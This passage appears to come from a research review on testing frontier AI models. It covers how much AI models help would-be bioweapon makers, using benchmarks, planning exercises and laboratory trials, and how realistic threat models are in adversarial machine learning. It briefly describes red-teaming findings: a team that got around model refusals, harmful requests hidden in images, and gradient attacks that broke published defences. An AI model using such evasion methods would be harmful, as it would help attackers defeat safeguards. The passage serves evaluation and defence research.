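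For another set, Gryphon asked virologists and molecular biologists about problems they had solved in their own careers. OpenAI turned their accounts into 50 open-ended questions.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, produced the Virology Capabilities Test. According to Zhang, virologists with doctorates wrote its 322 questions, each built on a laboratory scenario, to test the know-how that virology laboratories need. OpenAI had been using an earlier version with 350 questions, some with images. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) switched to the newer version in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* after outside reviewers recommended it.

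Outside reviewers also prompted OpenAI to add a test that no model could have seen. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 procedures that they had personally used. Anyone who had adapted a procedure from a publication had to change at least several steps. For each procedure, the scientist invented three realistic mistakes and described the failed result. The model had to work out what had gone wrong. An older test, ProtocolQA, puts more obvious errors into published procedures.

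| Test | Form of answer | Human scores | AI models, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | Expert consensus 80%; expert at the 80th percentile 63% | All above 63%, none above 80% |
| SecureBio virology questions, earlier version | Multiple choice | Average 40% | All above 40% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Short answer | Expert consensus 54%; median expert 42% | All below 42% |
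| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | Expert at the 80th percentile 36.4% | All below 36.4% |

The human scores on the first test suggest that its questions depend on particular experience. The median expert scored 57 per cent, far below the consensus, so even specialists lacked much of what their colleagues knew. This gap also makes "expert level" ambiguous. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 69 per cent, using the most common of ten answers to each question, which was better than the median expert but well below the experts' consensus.

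Models have improved since August 2025. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that a version of Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July 2026, outscored all previously tested models on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks.

### What a multiple-choice question can hold

Strictly speaking, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody has written it into a question. Gryphon mostly collected relational tacit knowledge, which people could have explained but had not. This knowledge is worth testing for because a model can pass it on in words. An answer to a question cannot demonstrate somatic knowledge, however, because someone who can describe a failed culture may still be unable to handle a culture properly.

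The multiple-choice format also makes recall easier. The surgeons in the airway study remembered more steps when prompted, and a list of possible answers is a strong prompt. Compared with experts, the AI models did well on the multiple-choice tests and poorly on the short-answer ones. The tests cover different material, so the format may not be the whole explanation. But a developer that relied only on the multiple-choice scores would have thought the models much more capable.

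A high score is perhaps best read as a sign of interactional expertise, meaning that the model can discuss the work and catch some mistakes as a practitioner would. For a beginner, consulting the model could be like telephoning a laboratory with a working laser, or like asking a go-between who had never built one. Only trials with people in laboratories can show which comparison fits. Specialists disagree about how much protection the need for tacit knowledge offers. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security.

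### Scientific and operational expertise

Olivia Shoemaker advises on AI at Frontier Design, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. In *Sandpaper Socks*, a talk to other evaluators, Shoemaker (2025) argued that evaluators concentrate on the science and neglect operations, meaning the logistical problems an attacker has to solve. A virologist, for example, may know why a culture fails but not how a terrorist group avoids the police. A terrorist group might accept a less effective weapon that is easier to hide, or decide that a conventional weapon is simpler, even though a scientist might assume it would want the most lethal one available.

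Frontier Design includes specialists in terrorism and crime in its red teams and has them work with scientists in small groups for a day, so that each side can challenge the other's unrealistic assumptions. It also pairs scientists with science fiction novelists and people from the film industry. Shoemaker's title comes from an exercise in which people suggest uses for socks made of sandpaper. The first suggestions mostly involve sanding things, but after a longer session one participant had invented a cult whose members wore the socks.

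Novelists may well widen the range of ideas, but they have no special knowledge of which ones an attacker would choose. The counterterrorism specialists know more about how groups behave, though mainly from other kinds of attack. The Global Terrorism Database lists 209,706 attacks over fifty years, and only 36 of them involved a biological weapon. Shoemaker gave no results from these mixed teams because most of the work is confidential.

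A later project co-authored by Shoemaker applied the same idea to grading. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, object that existing tests leave out non-biological parts of the threat and ignore differences between attackers. They put 1,010 prompts to a model and had the answers rated by 15 specialists, including microbiologists, biodefence experts and people who knew how terrorists and states run covert operations. The specialists rated each answer's accuracy and completeness, and estimated how likely an ordinary user would be to accept it instead of trying again or looking elsewhere. This brings deployment knowledge into the test, although the specialists were guessing at users' behaviour, which nobody observed.

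### The RAND planning exercise

In 2023, RAND, an American research institute, worked with Gryphon to test scientific and operational planning together. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe how twelve teams of three played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two language models, which the report calls A and B. The recommended team combined a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write a plan, and they did no laboratory work.

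Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9. They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and scored the plans again. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that strength in one could not fully make up for weakness in the other. For example, one team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology because it had built its plan on mistaken biological assumptions. Its combined score was 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

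Casagrande described the results to the Senate forum in December 2023, a month before RAND published them. In his preliminary reading, teams with a language model planned the operational side significantly better, with no significant difference on the scientific side. RAND's main published finding was that the models made no significant difference to the combined score. Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64).

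The two accounts are partly about different measures. The operational averages in the table below are calculated from each team's published biological and combined scores.

| Teams | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4.13 | 3.1 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 3.63 | 3.9 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 3.13 | 2.8 | 2.96 |

Casagrande's reading fits the results for model A, whose teams did better on operations in three scenarios and equally well in the fourth, but not those for model B. Each row covers only four teams, so one unusually good or bad plan can change an average considerably, and Casagrande warned that there were few teams. The combined score does not show the possible operational advantage, and the early reading on its own gives the impression that it applied to both models.

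RAND also added three teams with different backgrounds. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all fifteen. This suggests that operational specialists need scientists as much as scientists need them, though two teams are thin evidence. The third team knew how to get around a model's refusals and received the highest score, 5.24. But only four experts scored its plan, and they did not hold the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success mainly to careful reading of the academic literature. They concluded that who was on a team appeared to matter more than whether it had a model.

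No plan was good enough to work, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers. The exercise also used models from summer 2023, and model A refused many detailed questions. The results are therefore poor evidence about current models, but the finding about team membership still matters to anyone designing such a test.

### Describing the attacker

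If results depend heavily on who takes part, evaluators need a way to specify whom the participants represent. In Zhang's taxonomy, completed in June 2026, an evaluator rates an imagined attacker on six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. Equipment has four levels and the other attributes have five, which allows 12,500 combinations. A small extremist cell might have little money but plenty of knowledge and time, which a label such as "low-resourced" would hide.

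The levels of prior knowledge draw on Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge, a standard model of how people acquire skill, and a study of weapons programmes by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. From lowest to highest, the levels are having no relevant knowledge, being able to follow a written procedure, being able to plan an approach, being able to carry out the work and fix problems alone, and having intuitive mastery. An evaluator who uses these levels has to decide whether the attacker lacks facts, which a model could supply, or practical skill, which it may not be able to.

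Zhang built the taxonomy from published research rather than interviews with investigators. It also covers only what attackers can do, so an evaluator would have to separately add the kind of preferences Shoemaker describes, such as choosing a weaker weapon to avoid detection.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of this work. Anthropic considers the details of its findings highly sensitive, and Amodei gave the senators only a coarse summary and offered them private briefings. OpenAI's tacit knowledge questions are secret, so other virologists cannot check whether the answers require experience or appear in a manual that the question writers overlooked. RAND did not name the two models it used, and Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of theirs because it refused so few dangerous requests.

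Much of this secrecy is justified, because publication could help an attacker and would spoil the tests. But the companies that commission the work also have an interest in the results, as Walsh observed of studies that AI companies fund. Developers could disclose more about their methods without revealing the questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting what an evaluation tests, how the developer ran it and how the results affected decisions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends precisely specified human baselines, because a score "above experts" means little unless readers know who the experts were.

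Ackerman and colleagues also made their test less dangerous to share by supplying the prompts without model answers. Specialists therefore have to judge each response afresh, and each of the 15 raters had 200 to 400 responses to read.

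## Laboratory trials of whether hands-on skill is still a barrier to misuse

A model that outscores virologists on a written test may still not help a beginner much if the necessary laboratory skill takes years to learn. But if a patient beginner can learn it from text, videos and failed attempts, developers who rely on the difficulty of laboratory work to prevent misuse are underestimating the danger.

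### The case that skill and organisation are the main barriers

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose study of weapons programmes informed Zhang's levels of attacker knowledge, has argued for years that biological weapons are much harder to make than officials believe. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians, managers and administrative staff who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that American scientists needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough about the organisms they worked with. A Soviet institute founded in the 1970s recruited excellent virologists, but they spent about five years learning techniques that civilian laboratories do not use, even with teachers from an older weapons institute.

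Ouagrham-Gormley's best example is a Soviet factory that received some 400 pages of instructions and a sample from the institute that had designed a weapon. The staff tried for two years to make the weapon and failed. The designers then came to work beside them, and it took three more years to produce a weapon, which differed from the original. She explains in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that instructions reflect the water, equipment, supplies and staff of the place where they were written, so people elsewhere have to adapt them. The laser builders Collins studied had needed less help, often only a visit and some telephone calls.

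Secrecy also makes learning harder. A covert programme keeps its people apart, so a scientist who is stuck may not know that a colleague has the answer. Its leaders tend to appoint people they trust over people who know the work, and a dentist once ran a facility in South Africa's programme. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a language model supplies more written instructions, which have never solved the problem of learning the work, and that beginners cannot tell which instructions are wrong.

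Former weapons scientists did not always share her view at first. When she asked a Russian scientist whether terrorists could make a particular weapon, he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process step by step. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and he eventually conceded that it was not so simple. She told Hear This Idea that American veterans reacted the same way. A safety team that asks a specialist only for an overall judgement may therefore get an answer that the specialist would withdraw after going through the steps.

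These histories are limited evidence about present risks. Most of them concern governments that wanted weapons they could manufacture in quantity, and a small group might settle for much less. The programmes also ended before anyone could ask a language model for help, so they cannot show how much that help would add to what people learned from documents and colleagues.

### The case that the steps can be put into words

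Brent and McKelvey argue that developers' safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, summarises their reasoning that the barrier consists of separate capabilities, such as obtaining materials or performing a technique, and that a model can describe each in words. On this view, the barrier is mostly what Collins would call relational tacit knowledge.

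Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned largely from the internet. His notes describe choosing between methods, working around practical constraints and finding out why something had gone wrong. They consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. They also talked with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

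The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined person can acquire practical skill without a teacher. It does not show that the skill was unnecessary, since he had to practise and troubleshoot like anyone else. It is also a single success, and people who tried something similar and gave up did not leave a comparable written account. Chemicals behave more predictably than living cells, so the case may be weaker evidence about biological work. A conversation with a model can show that its instructions are accurate, but not that a beginner could follow them.

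In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. If so, the Soviet factory's difficulties are weak evidence about an attacker with modest aims. The three belong to a group of SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which makes them good judges of which skills are basic. But people who have practised a skill for years may also underestimate how hard it is to learn, as Ouagrham-Gormley's weapons scientists did.

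Both sides accept that laboratory work takes know-how, but they disagree about how much an attacker needs and whether a beginner with a computer can acquire that much alone. Researchers can test at least part of this by putting beginners in a laboratory.

### Eight people in a laboratory, and plans on paper

In 2024 the published evidence favoured those who doubted that AI increased the risk of misuse. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully raise the risk of an attack compared with the internet alone. It also said that researchers lacked a detailed account of how access to information leads to real harm.

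Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in which eight people attempted basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. According to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic saw no sign of uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without it. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. But eight people are far too few to settle the question, and if nearly everyone succeeds at an easy task, an AI model has little room to help.

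Several Anthropic trials that tested written plans gave much clearer results. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric. People who had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and tacit knowledge.

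AI models have helped beginners just as clearly in solving biology problems at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and design problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

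Novices using the models often scored lower than the models did alone. A person who cannot judge an answer may persuade a model to abandon a good one, or may not ask for it. The score a model gets working alone can therefore overstate how much it would help a beginner, even before any lab work begins.

### The Active Site trial

Anthropic also helped sponsor a much larger laboratory trial through the Frontier Model Forum. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked through 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic,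 Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

The five tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The three core tasks were keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them any techniques. They received only a goal for each task and had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as many times as they liked.

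Participants could not email or message anyone for help, and they could read online forums but not post, so only the group with AI could ask questions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Very few people in either group completed the core workflow, and the group with AI did no better. The researchers had expected AI to double the completion rate, as had the specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) who made forecasts for a companion study.

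| Share completing the core workflow | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, they would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The result is much stronger evidence against the dramatic improvement that the forecasters expected than against a modest one.

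The individual tasks give some reason to suspect that AI had a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the group with AI succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7 against 62.5 per cent) and significant. The group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner.

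Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made success in a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling, although they estimated an 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit. The pooled analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with AI completed all but the final step of the DNA task. The people with AI therefore seem to have got further before they got stuck.

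### Why both sides can cite it

People who think hands-on skill is still a barrier can point out that almost 95 per cent of the participants with AI failed, even though they had a well-equipped laboratory, materials supplied on request, simplified tasks and no police to avoid. An attacker would have none of those advantages. The same models had made novices four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but they made little difference to how many people completed the laboratory work.

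People who doubt that hands-on skill is still a barrier can point out that nine beginners completed the core workflow in eight weeks without a teacher, five of them without AI. The trial's planners had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, who shows them how to avoid contamination and recognise healthy cells. Over half of the participants with only the internet succeeded at cell culture. An attacker might also have more than eight weeks, and someone who can keep trying benefits from reaching the later steps.

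Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys sterile technique, or the look of a healthy cell, better than text can. Ouagrham-Gormley similarly notes that biologists talk about cells that look happy but cannot say what a happy cell looks like. A video can show that look without anyone having to describe it. Videos therefore support her view that text is not enough, but weaken her claim that people must learn such things side by side over months.

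Despite the rating, participants with AI sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day and turned to them more often than to any one website. The ranking compares YouTube with each model separately, so it may understate how useful the models were together, since participants could switch between them. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to believe that it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. About 40 per cent of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph, so they never asked a model to judge how their work looked, which text describes poorly.

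### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, gave a different explanation for many of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task. It began with a puzzle that required no manual skill, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them.

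According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 60 people with AI tried something that could have worked. Of the others, 27 used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt and four used the wrong method. Twelve of the 29 produced the correct DNA, a success rate of 41 per cent. That is about twice the rate implied by the original analysis, in which 12 successes among the 56 people who had requested the right pieces looked like a failure of hands-on skill. Many of those 56 had ordered wrong pieces as well as right ones.

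The people who solved the puzzle may also have been better at everything else, so 41 per cent is best read as an upper limit. Seventeen people failed even with a sound design, which suggests that the manual work was still difficult. But much of the apparent lack of manual skill was due to bad advice that beginners did not recognise as bad.

Ouagrham-Gormley had warned that this would happen. However, beginners' inability to check advice may not remain a protection, because they don't need to check advice that is right. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the older models handled badly written questions much worse. They expect that a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

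### Newer models and tests

Developers have released several stronger generations of models since the trial, and researchers have begun to test them on the everyday decisions that Ouagrham-Gormley says written protocols leave out. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 cases of scientists modifying a published protocol for their own experiments, and asked nine models to make the same changes. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2 per cent of the rubric points, and the others between 34.1 and 47.1 per cent. The best current models can therefore do a good part of this work, but still miss much of what a practising scientist would take into account. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces another 100 routine tasks in which models must interpret raw laboratory results.

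These tests are harder and more realistic than multiple-choice questions about virology, but they still measure what the model can do alone, not what a beginner can do with it. The start-up Reflection AI tested both when it released Beam, a model that anyone can download, in November 2026. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam alone scored 61 per cent on a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, on which 31 per cent is enough to beat the median expert. The company then gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person who scored 56 accounted for about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's points.

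Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. Its trial is weak support for that conclusion because it had no internet-only comparison group. Participants also had little science education and only a single afternoon, whereas Anthropic allowed up to two days and found a large effect. Reflection AI acknowledges that a trial on paper does not capture tacit knowledge, laboratory skill or troubleshooting, and says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. Its rating of Beam's biological risk as "Limited" is therefore based on written tests and a comparison with other downloadable models.

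Anthropic is more cautious and does not count on a lack of hands-on skill to prevent misuse. It already treats several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. For Mythos 5.1, it instead assessed whether the model could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new weapon, and concluded that it could not. That conclusion depended largely on the judgement of a few specialists, and Anthropic has not disclosed any independent assessment of their evidence.

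### What would settle the dispute

The most useful next step would be to repeat the Active Site trial with current models and many more people. By a standard calculation, the trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 12 per cent. If participants had more time, more of them would probably finish, and the trial could then use fewer people. Researchers should also record whether each failure came from a bad design or poor technique, since the first analysis of the Active Site data mixed the two together.

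The result would be much easier to interpret if the trial had a third group that could use the internet and consult an experienced biologist. If this mentored group did far better than the internet-only group, and the AI group did almost as well as the mentored group, Brent and McKelvey would be right that a model can supply the missing know-how. If the AI group had sound designs but still failed in the lab far more often than the mentored group, hands-on skill would still be a barrier, and better advice alone would be unlikely to remove it.

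Such a trial would still cover only the laboratory stage. Ouagrham-Gormley's argument also concerns producing a weapon at scale, holding a team together and doing all of it in secret, and no one can ethically run an experiment on that. She proposes that researchers instead watch scientists use AI in their ordinary experiments and record where they get stuck and how they recover. This would be safe and show how AI is used in practice. But trained scientists notice bad advice that a beginner would follow, so the findings would apply more to skilled attackers than to the novices studied in most trials so far.

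## Security practitioners, attackers' habits and tests of hacking ability

People who protect websites, email and company networks see attacks every working day, whereas biosecurity specialists have very few real attacks to learn from. Security staff therefore know which methods attackers choose, how much effort they spend and when they give up. Researchers who studied how to fool AI systems in the 2010s mostly lacked this knowledge, and the attackers they imagined were rather different from real ones.

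### The attacker in research papers

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. In the best-known kind, a researcher takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and changes it so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier mislabels it.

To find the alteration, the researcher uses the gradient, which shows how much the model's error would rise or fall if each number in the image changed a little. They move every number slightly in the direction that raises the error, compute the gradient again and repeat. A limit, ε, keeps the changes small. For small colour images it is often 8/255, which lets a colour value on a scale from 0 to 255 move by at most 8.

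A simplified model shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it scores an image by multiplying each of 3,072 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. Shifting each value up or down by 8/255 at random typically moves the score by only about 0.02, because the changes mostly cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can shift each value by the same amount in the harmful direction, so that the changes add up to 0.96.

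Such an attacker has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the answers.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that most papers on defending against adversarial examples studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a particular security problem. They asked which attackers would need to make changes people can't see. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but the viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate a cropped picture or a film of a television screen. A malware writer needs the program to keep working, but nobody will compare it by eye with the original.

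*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) reports that the field of adversarial machine learning had produced more than 2,300 papers in six years, but it also cites a survey in which almost 90 per cent of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Nicholas Carlini, one of the best-known attack researchers, was also urging his colleagues to work on real systems. In a talk that year, he pointed out that people who try to get malware past a detector can hardly query it and do not know which features it examines (Carlini, 2021).

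### A hundred phishing pages

In July 2022, researchers and security staff met for a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Several people from industry said that "Real attackers guess". Some of those present then looked for evidence. Academics from two universities wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) with staff from Meta and the security companies Norton and Robust Intelligence.

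They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident involving gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its detector of phishing pages, which imitate the website of a bank or another company to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which human experts had to sort. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. The team went through 100 of the rest by hand.

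The attackers had cropped, stretched, masked or blurred company logos, or put patterns in the background. These tricks are decades old, but they still worked against a modern detector that compares pages by their appearance. Attackers can think of them without having a copy of the detector. Someone who has made phishing pages for years probably knows that an altered logo sometimes gets past a detector.

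The sample cannot rule out more sophisticated attackers. It came from one company in one month and contained pages the detector was unsure about. If an attacker had computed a change that made the detector confident a page was harmless, nobody would have sent that page to the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that some real attackers may use gradients, although nobody can yet prove it, and they call for research on how to recognise such attacks afterwards. Evidence was still lacking in 2026, when *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on software that detects network intrusions, cited their finding and added that outsiders normally cannot query such systems.

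A phishing page also has to fool a person, which most of the technical research had ignored. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed screenshots to 470 people. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and half saw pages that had evaded a detector. People spotted the pages from Apruzzese's collection more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so the crude tricks lost the attackers some victims. Yuan and colleagues had also altered some pages themselves. Adding typing errors made pages noticeably less convincing, but pages with three other kinds of alteration fooled people about as well as unaltered phishing pages.

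The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than people reading their email. Even so, the study suggests why attackers might one day want subtler methods. A change nobody can see would not put off victims, and criminals might adopt it if someone sold a cheap tool for making it.

### What an attack costs

Practitioners tend to ask what resources an attack takes and whether an easier one would work. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A researcher who counts queries would prefer the winners' method, but a criminal in a hurry might prefer the third-place team's.

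Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in an online discussion that the team quotes that adversarial examples are cheap to compute. The expensive part, he said, is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable trace. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

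Many of the papers also tested a model on its own, whereas a company surrounds its model with other defences. Facebook's spam detector has four layers. The upper layers, some of which do not use machine learning, stop mass attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by querying it repeatedly. Deep learning, the technique most of the papers study, helps most in the bottom layer, which few messages reach. The system responds with a delay, so a spammer whose message disappears may not know which layer caught it or whether a model was involved.

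Surveys give some idea of how often researchers' assumptions about attackers' access hold in practice. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could reach. Only 4.1 per cent reported that outsiders could both inspect the model and send it inputs, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6 per cent reported that outsiders had the access needed for a black-box attack.

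Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often "too generous with the attacker". Eight of the eleven black-box attacks they compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and in total about 29 per cent of respondents allowed at least 100. Only 4.8 per cent set a limit between 100 and 1,000, but that figure makes the attacks look less practical than they are, because it leaves out systems that allow more queries or have no limit. All six kinds of attack in the survey were possible against some of the systems, so attackers do sometimes have the access that researchers assume, though less often than the research suggests.

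### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, building on its existing red teaming. By October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from that work, several of them about how to write a threat model.

Microsoft's team advises testers to start with a harm that could occur in the real world and work backwards to how someone might cause it. Starting with a favourite attack may reveal only a weakness that hardly matters. The same language model could help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records, where a mistake would do far more damage. The person who causes the harm need not be an attacker, so the team also plays ordinary users, including people in distress who turn to a chatbot for advice.

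Another lesson is to test the whole system. In one product that processed video, the team found an outdated component with a well-known kind of flaw, which could have given an outsider access to internal resources. The flaw had nothing to do with AI, and a test of the model alone would have missed it. In other operations, the team combined several small weaknesses in the model and the software around it to reach private data.

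The team also found that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model usually refused harmful requests when testers typed them but often complied when testers put the same requests in an image. Methods written by hand also circulate much more widely on internet forums than computed ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues adapt an old security saying, that real hackers log in rather than break in, to suggest that real attackers of AI write prompts.

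These lessons come from professionals imitating attackers, so they are weaker evidence of what criminals do than the phishing pages are. The team also gives no figures comparing simple and computed attacks. But it has seen far more working products than most researchers have, and Kahneman and Klein would trust that kind of experience because a tester learns quickly whether an attempt has succeeded. For subjects beyond its own experience, such as medicine and weapons, the team has brought in outside specialists to judge answers where it found AI graders less reliable.

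### Why researchers study the worst case

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) had already explained in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* why researchers study such a powerful attacker. Their example is a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the failure, but someone searching for it may find it quickly. If even an attacker with full knowledge cannot make the system fail, chance events are unlikely to do so either. They also follow a principle from cryptography that a defence should remain secure when the enemy knows how it works, since such secrets tend to get out.

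A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one who has to guess, provided that both may make the same changes. The reverse does not hold, and weak tests have made defences look stronger than they were. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested nine defences accepted at a leading conference and got around seven of them. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) reports similar experiments, in which stronger attacks sharply lowered the accuracy of defences that had looked robust.

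The problem has persisted. SABRE, a defence presented at a top security conference in 2024, had seemed to stop most attacks. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, corrected one line of its testing code, and the defence then stopped none. Its developers revised the code three times, and he defeated each version with a similarly small change. The published results had contained a warning sign, because on one task the model was more accurate under attack than without one.

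Gradients can also reveal weaknesses that an attacker could find in other ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, a 2025 study, addresses the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients. It argues that an attacker could instead make random changes, keep the best one and continue from there. On this view, using gradients mostly saves time.

The phishing attackers knew less about the model than the attacker in the papers, but they could alter a page as much as they liked. A defence that stops every change of up to 8 brightness levels offers no guarantee against a stretched logo. Carlini and colleagues accept this and call the small-change threat model "highly limited", but they argue that it is a well-defined exercise and that a system that fails even this test will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. Ian Goodfellow, then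 at Google Brain, co-wrote both this argument and the earlier complaint about toy games, so the two positions are compatible. Someone protecting a product needs to know which changes attackers actually make, and then test those changes with the strongest search available.

### Meta's test of hacking ability

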